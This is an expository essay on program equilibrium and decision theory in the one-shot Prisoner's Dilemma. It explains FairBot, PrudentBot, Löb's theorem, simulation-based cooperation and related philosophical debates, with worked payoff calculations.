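In the 1960s, the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should both cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a later version by J. V. Howard. One player, Row, observes that the other, Column, is very similar to himself and in the same situation. He concludes that Column will make the same choice he does, just as two good students given the same sum will get the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and Row should cooperate because mutual cooperation is better for him. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality, and he thought players could use it as long as they knew that they had similar mental abilities.

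A causal decision theorist can agree that the two choices will match and still reject the conclusion, because Row's decision is only evidence of what Column will do.

Suppose an EDT agent thinks that the other player will make the same choice with probability r, whichever option the agent picks. Cooperating is then worth 50r + 10(1 − r) = 10 + 40r, and defecting is worth 30r + 70(1 − r) = 70 − 40r. The agent therefore cooperates if r is above 0.75, regardless of why the choices are likely to match.

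Supporters of TDT and FDT think it matters why two players choose alike. Technically Exists' *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma*, a blog post, contrasts a prediction based on an agent's decision function with one based on the agent's date of birth. Both could be accurate, but only the first depends on how the agent decides. Similarly, if people born in the same month tended to choose alike, Row's decision would still not determine Column's. The students' answers depend on the same calculation, but two players who are merely alike may not share one. Oesterheld, one of the two researchers behind the box-selling case, says in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, that it is hard to judge how similar even a brother is in this respect. Exact copies of computer programs, by contrast, are common.

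Superrationality is also too narrow for orthonormal's list. It applies only to players who face the same decision, and in Newcomb's problem Omega decides whether to fill a box, while the agent decides which boxes to take. According to Technically Exists, a superrational agent therefore two-boxes, even if it knows that Omega is superrational.

Schwarz would instead keep CDT and make the players care about each other. Suppose each player adds w times the other's payoff to its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 50 + 50w and defecting 70 + 10w. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 10 + 70w and defecting 30 + 30w. A CDT agent will therefore cooperate in both cases if w is above 1/2. But with these values the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agent also cooperates with defectors, who leave it with 10 in the original payoffs. Concern for others also doesn't prevent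 new dilemmas, because two generous people can want incompatible things. The writer and the illustrator may wish each other well and still disagree about the scene. *Decision Theories* uses that example because, as Yudkowsky had pointed out, ideas about fairness distort people's intuitions about the more familiar versions.

### Letting the players read each other

In the 1980s, the economist Ken Binmore criticized theories that assume an opponent reasons as the player does. Barasz and colleagues quote his comparison with a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he played correctly and would have won if the others had too. Binmore did not think cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was rational, but he suggested modeling players as computing machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before the game. A player could then examine its opponent instead of assuming that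 they reason alike.

orthonormal's tournament works this way. The reader who objected that its programs are no longer playing the Prisoner's Dilemma was in a sense correct. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, treat the choice of programs as a separate game built on top of the original one. A player in the original game cannot alter the opponent's move by changing its own. In the program game, replacing one program with another can alter the opponent's move, because the opponent reads the replacement. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Cooperation can be part of such an equilibrium, although it is never an equilibrium of the original game.

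Exchanging code is not enough to produce cooperation. The CDT program in the tournament can read its opponent's code but still defects against a copy of itself. The code also has to reveal how a program will behave. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player could always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the program game would have the same pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes as the original game.

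These results concern agents that can predict each other, so they give no reason to cooperate with a stranger one knows nothing about. As in Newcomb's problem, even a programmer who follows CDT would want to submit a cooperative program, because the choice of code causes the opponent's response.

### Programs that recognize their copies

The earliest solution is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Howard and the economist R. Preston McAfee each described one. Moshe Tennenholtz published it again in 2004, when he introduced program equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

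If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 50. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects against them and they get at most 30, so submitting CliqueBot is an equilibrium for the two players. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. This is because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back. It therefore meets both of orthonormal's demands.

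A trivial difference between the programs is enough to end the cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a copy with one extra comment in its code, which the original will treat as a different program. Oesterheld mentions an extra space, or a programmer who writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of putting the cooperate case first. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of these programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

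A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to choose them in advance, and a rule that mentions particular programs looks ad hoc. The two programmers can agree on the exact text to submit if they can talk beforehand, but usually not if they write complicated programs independently and at different times.

Looser checks of the text are also unsafe. Many entries in an early LessWrong tournament searched the opponent's code for particular words. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained such words but defected anyway. More robust designs depend on what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. Oesterheld acknowledges that "robust" is informal here and that the literature has no agreed definition of it, as it does for Nash equilibrium.

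### The tournament version of TDT

CliqueBot is a solution to one game, whereas orthonormal wanted a general decision theory. The third part of the tournament series therefore tries to write TDT as a program. The first attempt works like this:

1. For each of X's options, take a simple program that always outputs that option.
2. Deduce what Y would do against that simple program, and work out the resulting payoff.
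3. Output the option with the highest payoff.

X reasons only about other programs, so spurious counterfactuals about its own output cannot affect its choice. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box for the program that always one-boxes and leaves it empty for the program that always two-boxes. X deduces this and one-boxes.

The same program, X, defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy, Y. Y defects against an unconditional cooperator because defecting yields 70 and cooperating yields 50. It also defects against an unconditional defector, where defecting yields 30 and cooperating yields 10. X deduces that Y would defect in both cases, so it values cooperating at 10 and defecting at 30.

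Another fault in the attempt is that a predictor might be able to work out what the constant programs do but not what X does, since X is more complicated. X would then one-box and find the box empty. To prevent this, orthonormal required X to deduce, before acting, that Y will treat X at least as well as Y treats the simple program. If X cannot deduce this, it plays a default equilibrium strategy. This check protects X from exploitation, but X still defects against its copy.

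The corrected version also considers conditional strategies, which are simple programs that deduce Y's move and respond by a fixed rule. With two moves, there are four possible rules, and they do as follows against a copy of X.

| Rule that X might imitate | Y's move against it | Payoff to X |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 10 |
| Always defect | Defect | 30 |
| Make the same move as Y | Cooperate | 50 |
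| Make the opposite move to Y | Defect | 10 |

Y cooperates with the third rule for the same reason that it one-boxes. The rule cooperates if it predicts that Y will cooperate, so Y gets 50 by cooperating and 30 by defecting. X chooses to imitate this rule, checks whether Y will cooperate with X, and cooperates if so. This matches Yudkowsky's own account of TDT, in which a TDT agent cooperates exactly when the other player would one-box if the agent were in Omega's place.

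orthonormal describes each rule as a deal that X might offer. X finds the best deal that Y would accept and keeps its side if it can deduce that Y will keep the other. Neither program has to send a message or make a binding promise. The same program handles one-player and zero-sum games correctly, because a constant rule is best in the former and the equilibrium guarantee carries over from the CDT program in the latter.

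The check is now circular, since X cooperates if it can prove that Y will, and Y cooperates if it can prove that X will. orthonormal argued that both proofs exist, but later added a warning that the main result, as written, is flawed. The flaw seemed fatal at first, but orthonormal then found a fix, which would have meant adding difficult steps or referring readers to complete proofs elsewhere.

One difficulty with the argument, described in a note credited to Nesov, is that X's check may fail even when a proof exists, because no general procedure can establish that a statement has no proof. If X limits its search, it may stop too soon, but if it never stops searching, it will fail to act in many situations. An oracle that could always determine whether a proof existed would solve the problem, but then the players would no longer be ordinary programs. The remaining option is to prove that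 the required proof is short enough for X to find.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

The circularity is easier to study in FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cannot be exploited as long as its formal system proves only truths, because it then cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it. But it is not obvious what two FairBots will do, since their definition seems consistent both with each finding a proof and cooperating, and with neither finding one and both defecting.

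Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate. The argument relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof", and ⊢ P for the claim that the formal system proves P. Löb's theorem states:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

In words, if the system can prove "if P has a proof, P is true", then it can prove P. It can therefore prove this conditional only for the statements it proves anyway, though one might expect a trustworthy system to prove it for every statement.

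Now let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The system can prove each of the following lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. This is how the two programs work.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
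5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Since A and B both have proofs, each program finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates. The argument does not require the programs to have the same code. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots can be written in different languages and even use different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove the facts used in the argument.

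Two FairBots cooperate with each other because FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and defects by default. Duclaux and colleagues also study the reverse, a program called CupodBot that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Exchanging the two moves throughout Slepnev's argument shows that two CupodBots defect against each other, so they do worse than two FairBots even though CupodBot sounds more trusting.

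They use the same symmetry to determine what happens when FairBot plays CupodBot, a problem Critch and two co-authors had left open. In their formal system, swapping the two moves turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so FairBot's search succeeds exactly when CupodBot's does. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because FairBot is unexploitable. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

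Some readers find it hard to connect Slepnev's proof with anything a player might think. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, a post that builds on a suggestion from James Payor, gives a more intuitive argument. A player betrays its opponent if it defects even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. The post redefines a fair player as one that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will not betray it. If the opponent provably cooperates, it provably does not betray the fair player, so the fair player cooperates. Fair players therefore never betray, and a fair player that knows its opponent is fair can use this fact to rule out betrayal and cooperate. This argument does not need Löb's theorem, but showing that the two definitions of fairness are equivalent does.

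FairBot satisfies both firm demands of the third criterion, and its cooperation does not depend on the wording of the code. However, it is not a decision theory, because it is a rule for one game and does not compare expected utilities. It only shows what a decision theory could achieve. It also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, which its creators' other program, PrudentBot, avoids doing. Barasz and colleagues claim only that their theorems show that a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical. The players need perfectly reliable access to each other's code and may have to do enormous computations.

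### Searches that have to end

A real program can examine only a limited number of proofs. FairBot with limit k searches every proof of up to k characters and defects if none shows that its opponent cooperates. Against itself, it seems bound to defect, because it would have to find a proof within that limit that it cooperates. A complete description of its search, which would include a search for a proof about another search, could not fit within k characters.

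Critch showed that this reasoning is mistaken, using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. If k is large enough, the two programs find the proof and cooperate. The proof only has to show, in general terms, that a short proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation, so it does not have to reproduce the search step by step. Unlike the simple version of FairBot, this program both always stops and cooperates with itself.

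Duclaux and colleagues specify the proof system exactly and check their results in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They also identify a case where these searches are not known to produce mutual cooperation. Suppose an opponent cooperates with everyone except one particular program, which it recognizes by a proof search with limit k. The opponent cooperates with FairBot because its search fails. To cooperate in return, FairBot must find a proof, also within limit k, that the opponent's search fails. Proving that no short proof exists may take a proof longer than k, in which case FairBot defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. Nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists, because this depends on an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs.

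### Simulating the opponent

A program could also run its opponent's code to find out what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever reaches an answer. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this problem with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, the program simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move.

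When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain is certain to end. It takes 1/ε runs on average, or 100 if ε is 0.01. The last run returns "cooperate" and every earlier run copies it, so both players cooperate.

Now suppose that an opponent cooperates with probability q. The simulating program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the primer's payoffs, any player's expected payoff is 30, plus 40 times the probability that the other player cooperates, minus 20 times the probability that it cooperates itself. The opponent therefore gets

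30 + 40(ε + (1 − ε)q) − 20q = 30 + 40ε + (20 − 40ε)q

An opponent that always defects has q = 0 and gets 30 + 40ε, while one that always cooperates gets 50. If ε is below 1/2, the opponent does best by always cooperating. If ε is exactly 1/2, its choice makes no difference to its payoff.

The simulating program does not strictly meet the demand never to cooperate with a defector, because it cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε. This lowers its average payoff from 30 to 30 − 20ε. When ε is 0.01, the average loss is only 0.2, and a smaller ε reduces it further but requires more simulation. Whether this counts as failure depends on whether the criterion applies to every possible result or to the program's average payoff.

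Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. A simulation corresponds to the previous round, and the chance of ending the chain corresponds to the first round. He generalizes this into a method for turning strategies for repeated games into programs for one-shot games. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), a follow-up by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a problem with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below 1/2, that is more than one, so the simulations can multiply without end.

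Simulation has a practical advantage over proof. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* explains, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, whereas a simulator only needs to run it. Programs of the two kinds can also cooperate with each other. FairBot can prove that if it cooperates, the simulating program will cooperate too, either outright or by copying FairBot's move. A proof that FairBot cooperates would therefore give FairBot the proof it needs that its opponent cooperates. By Löb's theorem, FairBot does cooperate, and so does the simulator.

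Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes another variant, a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The proved statement can't be a spurious counterfactual, because the program cooperates as soon as it finds the proof, so the opponent must cooperate too. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, and the pair is an equilibrium.

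### Populations of programs and programs written by machines

In an equilibrium, no player gains by switching programs, but players may not reach one. Duclaux and colleagues examine this with a set of eight programs, including the two constant ones, FairBot with a limit (which they call DupocBot) and CupodBot. They find three groups of equilibria. Both players always cooperate in the first and always defect in the second, while the third is an intermediate equilibrium where both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits FairBot with probability at least 1/9.

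They then simulate populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population that they started from a random mixture of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. With a set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. FairBot was often joined by unconditional cooperators, which do just as well when no defectors are left. Defectors can invade a population of only unconditional cooperators, but none of the eight programs does better than FairBot in a population of FairBots.

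In further experiments, the programs got only partial information about their opponents. Cooperation generally increased with the amount of information, except in narrow ranges where the programs had little. These results depend on which programs are in the set. Running the proof searches would take far too long, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out mathematically what each pair would do, made an assumption about the unsolved cases, and used the results as payoffs. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations of the original eight programs still reached full cooperation.

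In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write Python programs that could read each other's code, and let the models rewrite them over ten rounds of competition. In each round, the programs played either a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated ten times or a game about collecting coins on a grid. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the repeated dilemma, the models settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves. The best model tested also correctly judged whether a strategy would keep cooperating with an unconditional cooperator for 88% of 239 existing strategies.

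This is only indirect evidence about the third criterion, because players in a repeated game can punish defection later, so even CDT agents may have reason to cooperate. It does suggest that a program could evaluate an opponent's code without a formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of the other player's program. But an approximate evaluation can be wrong, so a program that relied on one would lose FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

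### When two agents favor different deals

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious deal, but many games have several. Suppose X and Y can each follow plan A, follow plan B or defect. X prefers plan A and Y prefers plan B. X's payoffs are listed first.

| | Y follows A | Y follows B | Y defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| X follows A | 60, 40 | 10, 10 | 10, 70 |
| X follows B | 10, 10 | 40, 60 | 10, 70 |
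| X defects | 70, 10 | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

Defecting is dominant for both players, so two CDT agents get 30 each. Both would do better under either plan A or plan B. If X and Y both run the tournament version of TDT, X finds that its best deal is "I will follow A if you do, and otherwise defect". Y would accept this from a simple program, because Y would get 40 instead of 30. Y likewise settles on the corresponding deal for plan B. X then tries to prove that Y will follow A, and Y tries to prove that X will follow B. Both fail, so they defect and get 30 each, although each would have accepted the other's proposal.

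orthonormal acknowledged this weakness, which arises because the program insists on its favorite deal or none. A more flexible program could accept its second choice, but then it would pay the opponent to be stubborn. Two flexible programs would still have to settle which of them gives way. When *Decision Theories* appeared, its author hoped that bargaining between such agents would end in a fair split, but did not know whether it would instead end in an escalation of threats.

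The same problem exists in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma if programs can randomize. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes a general result, known as a folk theorem, that program equilibria can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself, which is 30 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. X could therefore propose that Y always cooperate while X defects 40% of the time. X would average 58 and Y would average 34, which is still better for Y than mutual defection. Y has to decide whether to accept 34 or hold out for 50 and risk getting 30. Oesterheld raises a milder version of this question, how a program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time, and says the answer is unclear.

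A theory can still meet the third criterion despite this issue, because the criterion requires mutual cooperation only with some agents. But the issue limits how far that success extends to other games, and Barasz and colleagues list it among their open problems. The natural counterparts of FairBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining problem, but don't provide a way to solve it. The problem is harder with three players, for example if they must divide a prize that they will lose unless a majority agrees on the split.

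## Whether to defect against an agent that always cooperates

FairBot meets both firm demands of the third criterion, but it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 50 when it could have gotten 70 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as FairBot's main fault. *Decision Theories* says only that a theory should "arguably" defect against a partner who would cooperate regardless.

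### The case for taking the extra 20

CooperateBot makes the same move whatever X's code is, so X is in effect playing a one-player game, choosing between payoffs of 50 and 70. orthonormal's second criterion requires a decision theory to always get the right answer in one-player games. If 70 is the right answer, the hedged demand that X defect against CooperateBot follows from this criterion, which orthonormal stated without a hedge.

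The reasons for cooperating with a copy do not apply to CooperateBot. An EDT agent that knows it faces CooperateBot is certain that CooperateBot will cooperate whichever move the agent makes. A CDT agent is equally certain and treats CooperateBot's move as fixed, and an FDT agent finds that CooperateBot does not compute the agent's decision function. All three compare a payoff of 50 for cooperating with 70 for defecting, so they defect. FairBot cooperates only because its rule checks whether the opponent will cooperate, not whether the opponent would do so anyway.

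A programmer can make the same mistake while trying to avoid it. Suppose X cooperates exactly when it can prove that its move and its opponent's will match. The programmer intends X to cooperate only with opponents whose moves depend on X's. But X can prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so proving that their moves match amounts to proving that X cooperates. X therefore cooperates exactly when it can prove that it cooperates, and by Löb's theorem it can. X has then also proved that if it defects, CooperateBot defects. This is a spurious counterfactual, true only because X does not defect, and it leaves X with 20 less than it would get by defecting.

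Binmore thought that rational behavior should include "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". In Rock, Paper, Scissors, hardly anyone would object to throwing paper against a player who always throws rock. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, exploitation lowers the total payoff. If X defects against CooperateBot, X gains 20 and CooperateBot loses 40, so the total falls from 100 to 80. Binmore's principle counts that loss only to the extent that X's own payoffs already do.

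The principle also requires judging what counts as bad play. Binmore considered all cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational, but an opponent can exploit only unconditional cooperation. A program that defects against FairBot gets 30, not 70. So one can accept Binmore's principle without accepting his view of cooperation between programs that read each other's code.

### Payoffs and kindness

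Many people feel that it is wrong to take advantage of someone who trusts them, and they may see FairBot's restraint as a virtue. Barasz and colleagues reply that it is too tempting to think of these programs as people. They describe someone with a common cold deciding whether to go out. She would rather stay at home and infect nobody. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and make her ill enough to need the hospital, where it might cause a full outbreak, but she knows that this is very unlikely.

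With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is CooperateBot. To cooperate, she would have to infect her friends in return for her mild symptoms, and nobody would think she was obliged to do that.

Barasz and colleagues call the example facetious but think it has a serious point. The world doesn't come with labels showing which things are agents. Things from viruses to governments behave as if they had goals, and with enough ingenuity, we could describe almost any of them as a CooperateBot in some dilemma. A rule of always repaying unconditional cooperation would then oblige us to cooperate with nearly everything.

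The example shows that an agent's constant cooperation is not in itself a reason to cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the example shows less about people. They write that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behavior and mutate accordingly. If someone cared about viruses as much as about her healthy friends, the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma. They add that both points apply far more to human beings than to viruses.

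The game is also not a Prisoner's Dilemma if guilt over exploiting CooperateBot would lower X's utility by more than 20 units. The disputed clause covers only cases where X prefers the exploitative outcome after counting everything it cares about.

Such cases are hard to imagine with money or prison sentences. *Decision Theories* suggests thinking about taste, because people who love one kind of music often consider another kind a waste of time. They might think that losing one artist's music would be a tragedy, and that another artist's fans would be better off without that artist's music. An agent that saw its partner's goal this way would feel little reluctance to defect. The example shows that some of the resistance to defecting comes from concerns the payoffs should already include, but it doesn't prove that defecting is admirable.

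### How PrudentBot works

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that keeps FairBot's advantages but does not spare CooperateBot. Their solution, PrudentBot, uses two formal systems. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and PA+1 is PA with the additional axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent Y if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

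- PA proves that Y cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that Y defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot cooperates with Y only if it can prove that Y cooperates with PrudentBot, which is FairBot's rule, and that Y defects against DefectBot. The second condition tests whether Y's cooperation depends on its opponent's. If Y cooperates even with DefectBot, PrudentBot has no reason to cooperate to get Y's cooperation.

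The DefectBot test needs the stronger system, PA+1, because proving that a cautious program such as FairBot defects against DefectBot requires ruling out an inconsistency in PA. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA already proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would mean that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent), but PA+1 has that consistency as an axiom.

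If PrudentBot used only PA for both conditions, it would never find a proof that either FairBot or its own copy defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against both FairBot and its copy.

The main theorem about PrudentBot has four parts. Each assumes that the formal systems prove only truths.

- PrudentBot is unexploitable. It cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, so the opponent really does cooperate.
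- PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects, and the DefectBot test fails.
- PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can verify that PA+1 has such a proof. With that condition out of the way, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. FairBot follows the matching rule, and Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation just as it does for two FairBots.
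- PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy. PA proves that DefectBot defects against PrudentBot, so PA+1 can prove that PrudentBot never finds the proof it would need to cooperate with DefectBot. The copy therefore passes the DefectBot test, and Löb's theorem again supplies the rest.

With the payoffs of *Decision Theories*, three programs do as follows against four opponents. The CDT program always defects here, because defection is dominant.

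| Opponent | CDT program | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| DefectBot | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| FairBot | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| PrudentBot | 30 | 50 | 50 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other two programs in every row. FairBot does better than the CDT program against programs that read their opponents, but worse against CooperateBot. Against these opponents, a program can therefore exploit unconditional cooperators without losing the benefits of mutual cooperation.

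PrudentBot does not exploit every opponent it could. Suppose Y cooperates with every program except DefectBot, which it recognizes by its code. Y passes both of PrudentBot's tests, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 50, even though any program other than DefectBot would get 70 by defecting against Y. PrudentBot misses this because it tests how Y acts against DefectBot, which is only a stand-in for how Y would act if PrudentBot itself defected.

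### Why the program needs a third party

Although the reference to DefectBot looks arbitrary, Barasz and colleagues prove that no condition on how Y treats PrudentBot can replace it for a broad class of programs called modal agents. A modal agent chooses its move entirely by whether certain statements about its opponent can be proved. These statements may describe the opponent's move against the agent itself or against a fixed set of simpler modal agents. FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are all modal agents.

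Now take a modal agent X that consults no other program, so its move depends only on what it can prove about its opponent's move against X. Suppose that X provably cooperates with FairBot. The argument is short:

1. PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.
2. FairBot can find that proof, so FairBot cooperates with X, and PA can prove this too.
3. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X.
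4. X's rule therefore has the same input in both games, a provable statement that the opponent cooperates.
5. So X makes the same move in both games and cooperates with CooperateBot.

An agent X of this kind has to choose between cooperating with FairBot and exploiting CooperateBot. The two opponents differ only in what they would have done if X had behaved differently, and their actual moves against X don't show that difference. X can detect it only by examining how they play against some other program.

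The tournament version of TDT gets the same information from the simple programs it considers imitating. One of them always defects, so TDT can discover that CooperateBot would cooperate with a defector, and it therefore defects and gets 70.

The theorem does not cover programs that read the opponent's text. A programmer could add the line "if the opponent's code is exactly CooperateBot's, defect" to FairBot, and the modified program would exploit that version of CooperateBot without running any test on DefectBot. But it would miss a CooperateBot with an extra comment in its code, the same weakness that makes CliqueBot fragile. Modal agents respond only to how an opponent behaves, so rewriting the opponent's code without changing its behavior makes no difference to them.

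### Programs that punish exploiters

PrudentBot earns more against CooperateBot than FairBot does, but other programs may defect against PrudentBot because it would defect against CooperateBot. They can do this even if PrudentBot never plays CooperateBot, because programs can read one another's code. For example, a punisher program could cooperate with a program X if PA proves that X cooperates with both the punisher and CooperateBot, and defect otherwise. The punisher cooperates with FairBot, CooperateBot and copies of itself, but it and PrudentBot defect against each other.

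FairBot therefore gets 50 from each punisher and PrudentBot gets 30. Exploiting gains 20 for every CooperateBot that a program meets and loses 20 for every punisher. If a fraction a of the opponents are CooperateBots and a fraction b are punishers, PrudentBot's average lead over FairBot is

20a − 20b = 20(a − b)

When mutual defection yields 30, PrudentBot benefits from exploiting CooperateBots only if they are more common than punishers. In 100 games, with 10 against CooperateBots and 5 against punishers, it gains 200 from the CooperateBots and loses 100 to the punishers, for a net gain of 100. If the numbers are reversed, it has a net loss of 100. The break-even point depends on the payoffs. If mutual defection yielded 40, PrudentBot would lose only 10 to each punisher, and exploitation would be a mistake only if punishers were more than twice as common as CooperateBots.

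This undermines the simple argument from one-player games. Within the game, X's move against CooperateBot affects only the two players' payoffs, but X's policy toward CooperateBot affects other games. This resembles counterfactual mugging, where a UDT agent pays $100 after tails because agents who would pay do better on average. If punishers outnumber CooperateBots, a programmer who wants the highest average payoff should submit a program that cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 50 instead of 70. A CDT agent that is already facing CooperateBot and can no longer change what punishers expect of it would defect and get 70.

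So it matters how common punishers are likely to be. Anyone can write a program that punishes or rewards any feature they choose in its opponent's code. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. TrollBot penalizes FairBot and PrudentBot for defecting against DefectBot, which is plainly a sensible choice. Someone could also write a program that penalizes cooperation with CooperateBot. The mere possibility of punishers is therefore no reason to cooperate with CooperateBot.

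Barasz and colleagues do not expect programs like TrollBot to arise naturally, and they suggest that PrudentBot is "good enough" among the modal agents one is likely to meet, though they admit that they have no formal version of this argument. Their confidence seems fair for a tournament of programs written to win prizes, because punishing exploiters lowers the punisher's own payoff. The punisher gets 30 from PrudentBot instead of the 50 it would have got by ignoring how PrudentBot treats others, and only CooperateBot benefits from the threat.

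Outside the tournament, it is easier to explain why someone would punish an exploiter. Someone who cares about the victims may be willing to accept a loss to do it, and people who see the exploitation may reasonably expect to be exploited later themselves. The second reason applies only to repeated games.

A punisher also has to protect itself. If it checked only how X treats CooperateBot, X could cooperate with CooperateBot, defect against the punisher and collect 70. Barasz and colleagues describe a program with a similar gap, JustBot, which cooperates with X if it can prove that X cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because JustBot behaves exactly as FairBot does. But a program that recognizes FairBot's code and cooperates only with FairBot will exploit JustBot.

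### Gauthier's cooperators and Danielson's

Philosophers debated this question before anyone wrote FairBot. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that self-interested agents have reason to keep agreements even when breaking them would pay. Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) sets out the reasoning for a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer makes whichever move has the higher expected value. A constrained maximizer cooperates if it expects more from cooperating than it would get if nobody cooperated.

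With the primer's payoffs, a constrained maximizer that assigns probability q to the other player cooperating expects 10 + 40q from cooperating. It cooperates if this is more than the 30 from mutual defection, which is true when q is above 1/2. It never considers the 70 it could get by defecting against a cooperator, so it cooperates with a person who always cooperates, much as FairBot does.

Gauthier then asks which disposition an agent should choose, assuming that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Others will defect against a straightforward maximizer, who therefore gets 30. If a fraction p of the others are constrained maximizers and the rest are straightforward, a constrained maximizer gets 50 with them and 30 with the rest, or 30 + 20p on average. This is never less than 30, so Gauthier concludes that it is rational to be a constrained maximizer.

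Mintoff points out that the conclusion follows only if these are the only dispositions available or if all others are clearly inferior. The calculation also assumes there are no unconditional cooperators to exploit. If a fraction a of the population cooperates unconditionally, a straightforward maximizer gets 30 + 40a and a constrained maximizer gets 30 + 20a + 20p. The straightforward maximizer therefore does better if unconditional cooperators outnumber constrained maximizers.

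In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson proposed a disposition he called reciprocal cooperation, which avoids this problem, and tested it in a tournament of programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a reciprocal cooperator cooperates if the other player would match its choice, whether that is to cooperate or to defect, and otherwise defects. In the population just described, it gets 70 from unconditional cooperators, 50 from constrained maximizers and 30 from everyone else, for an average of 30 + 40a + 20p. If a is 0.3 and p is 0.2, the averages are 42 for straightforward maximizers, 40 for constrained maximizers and 46 for reciprocal cooperators.

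An agent arrives at Danielson's rule if it knows how the other player's move depends on its own and picks the move with the better payoff.

| Other player's rule | X cooperates | X defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 50 | 70 |
| Always defect | 10 | 30 |
| Make the same move as X | 50 | 30 |
| Make the opposite move to X | 10 | 70 |

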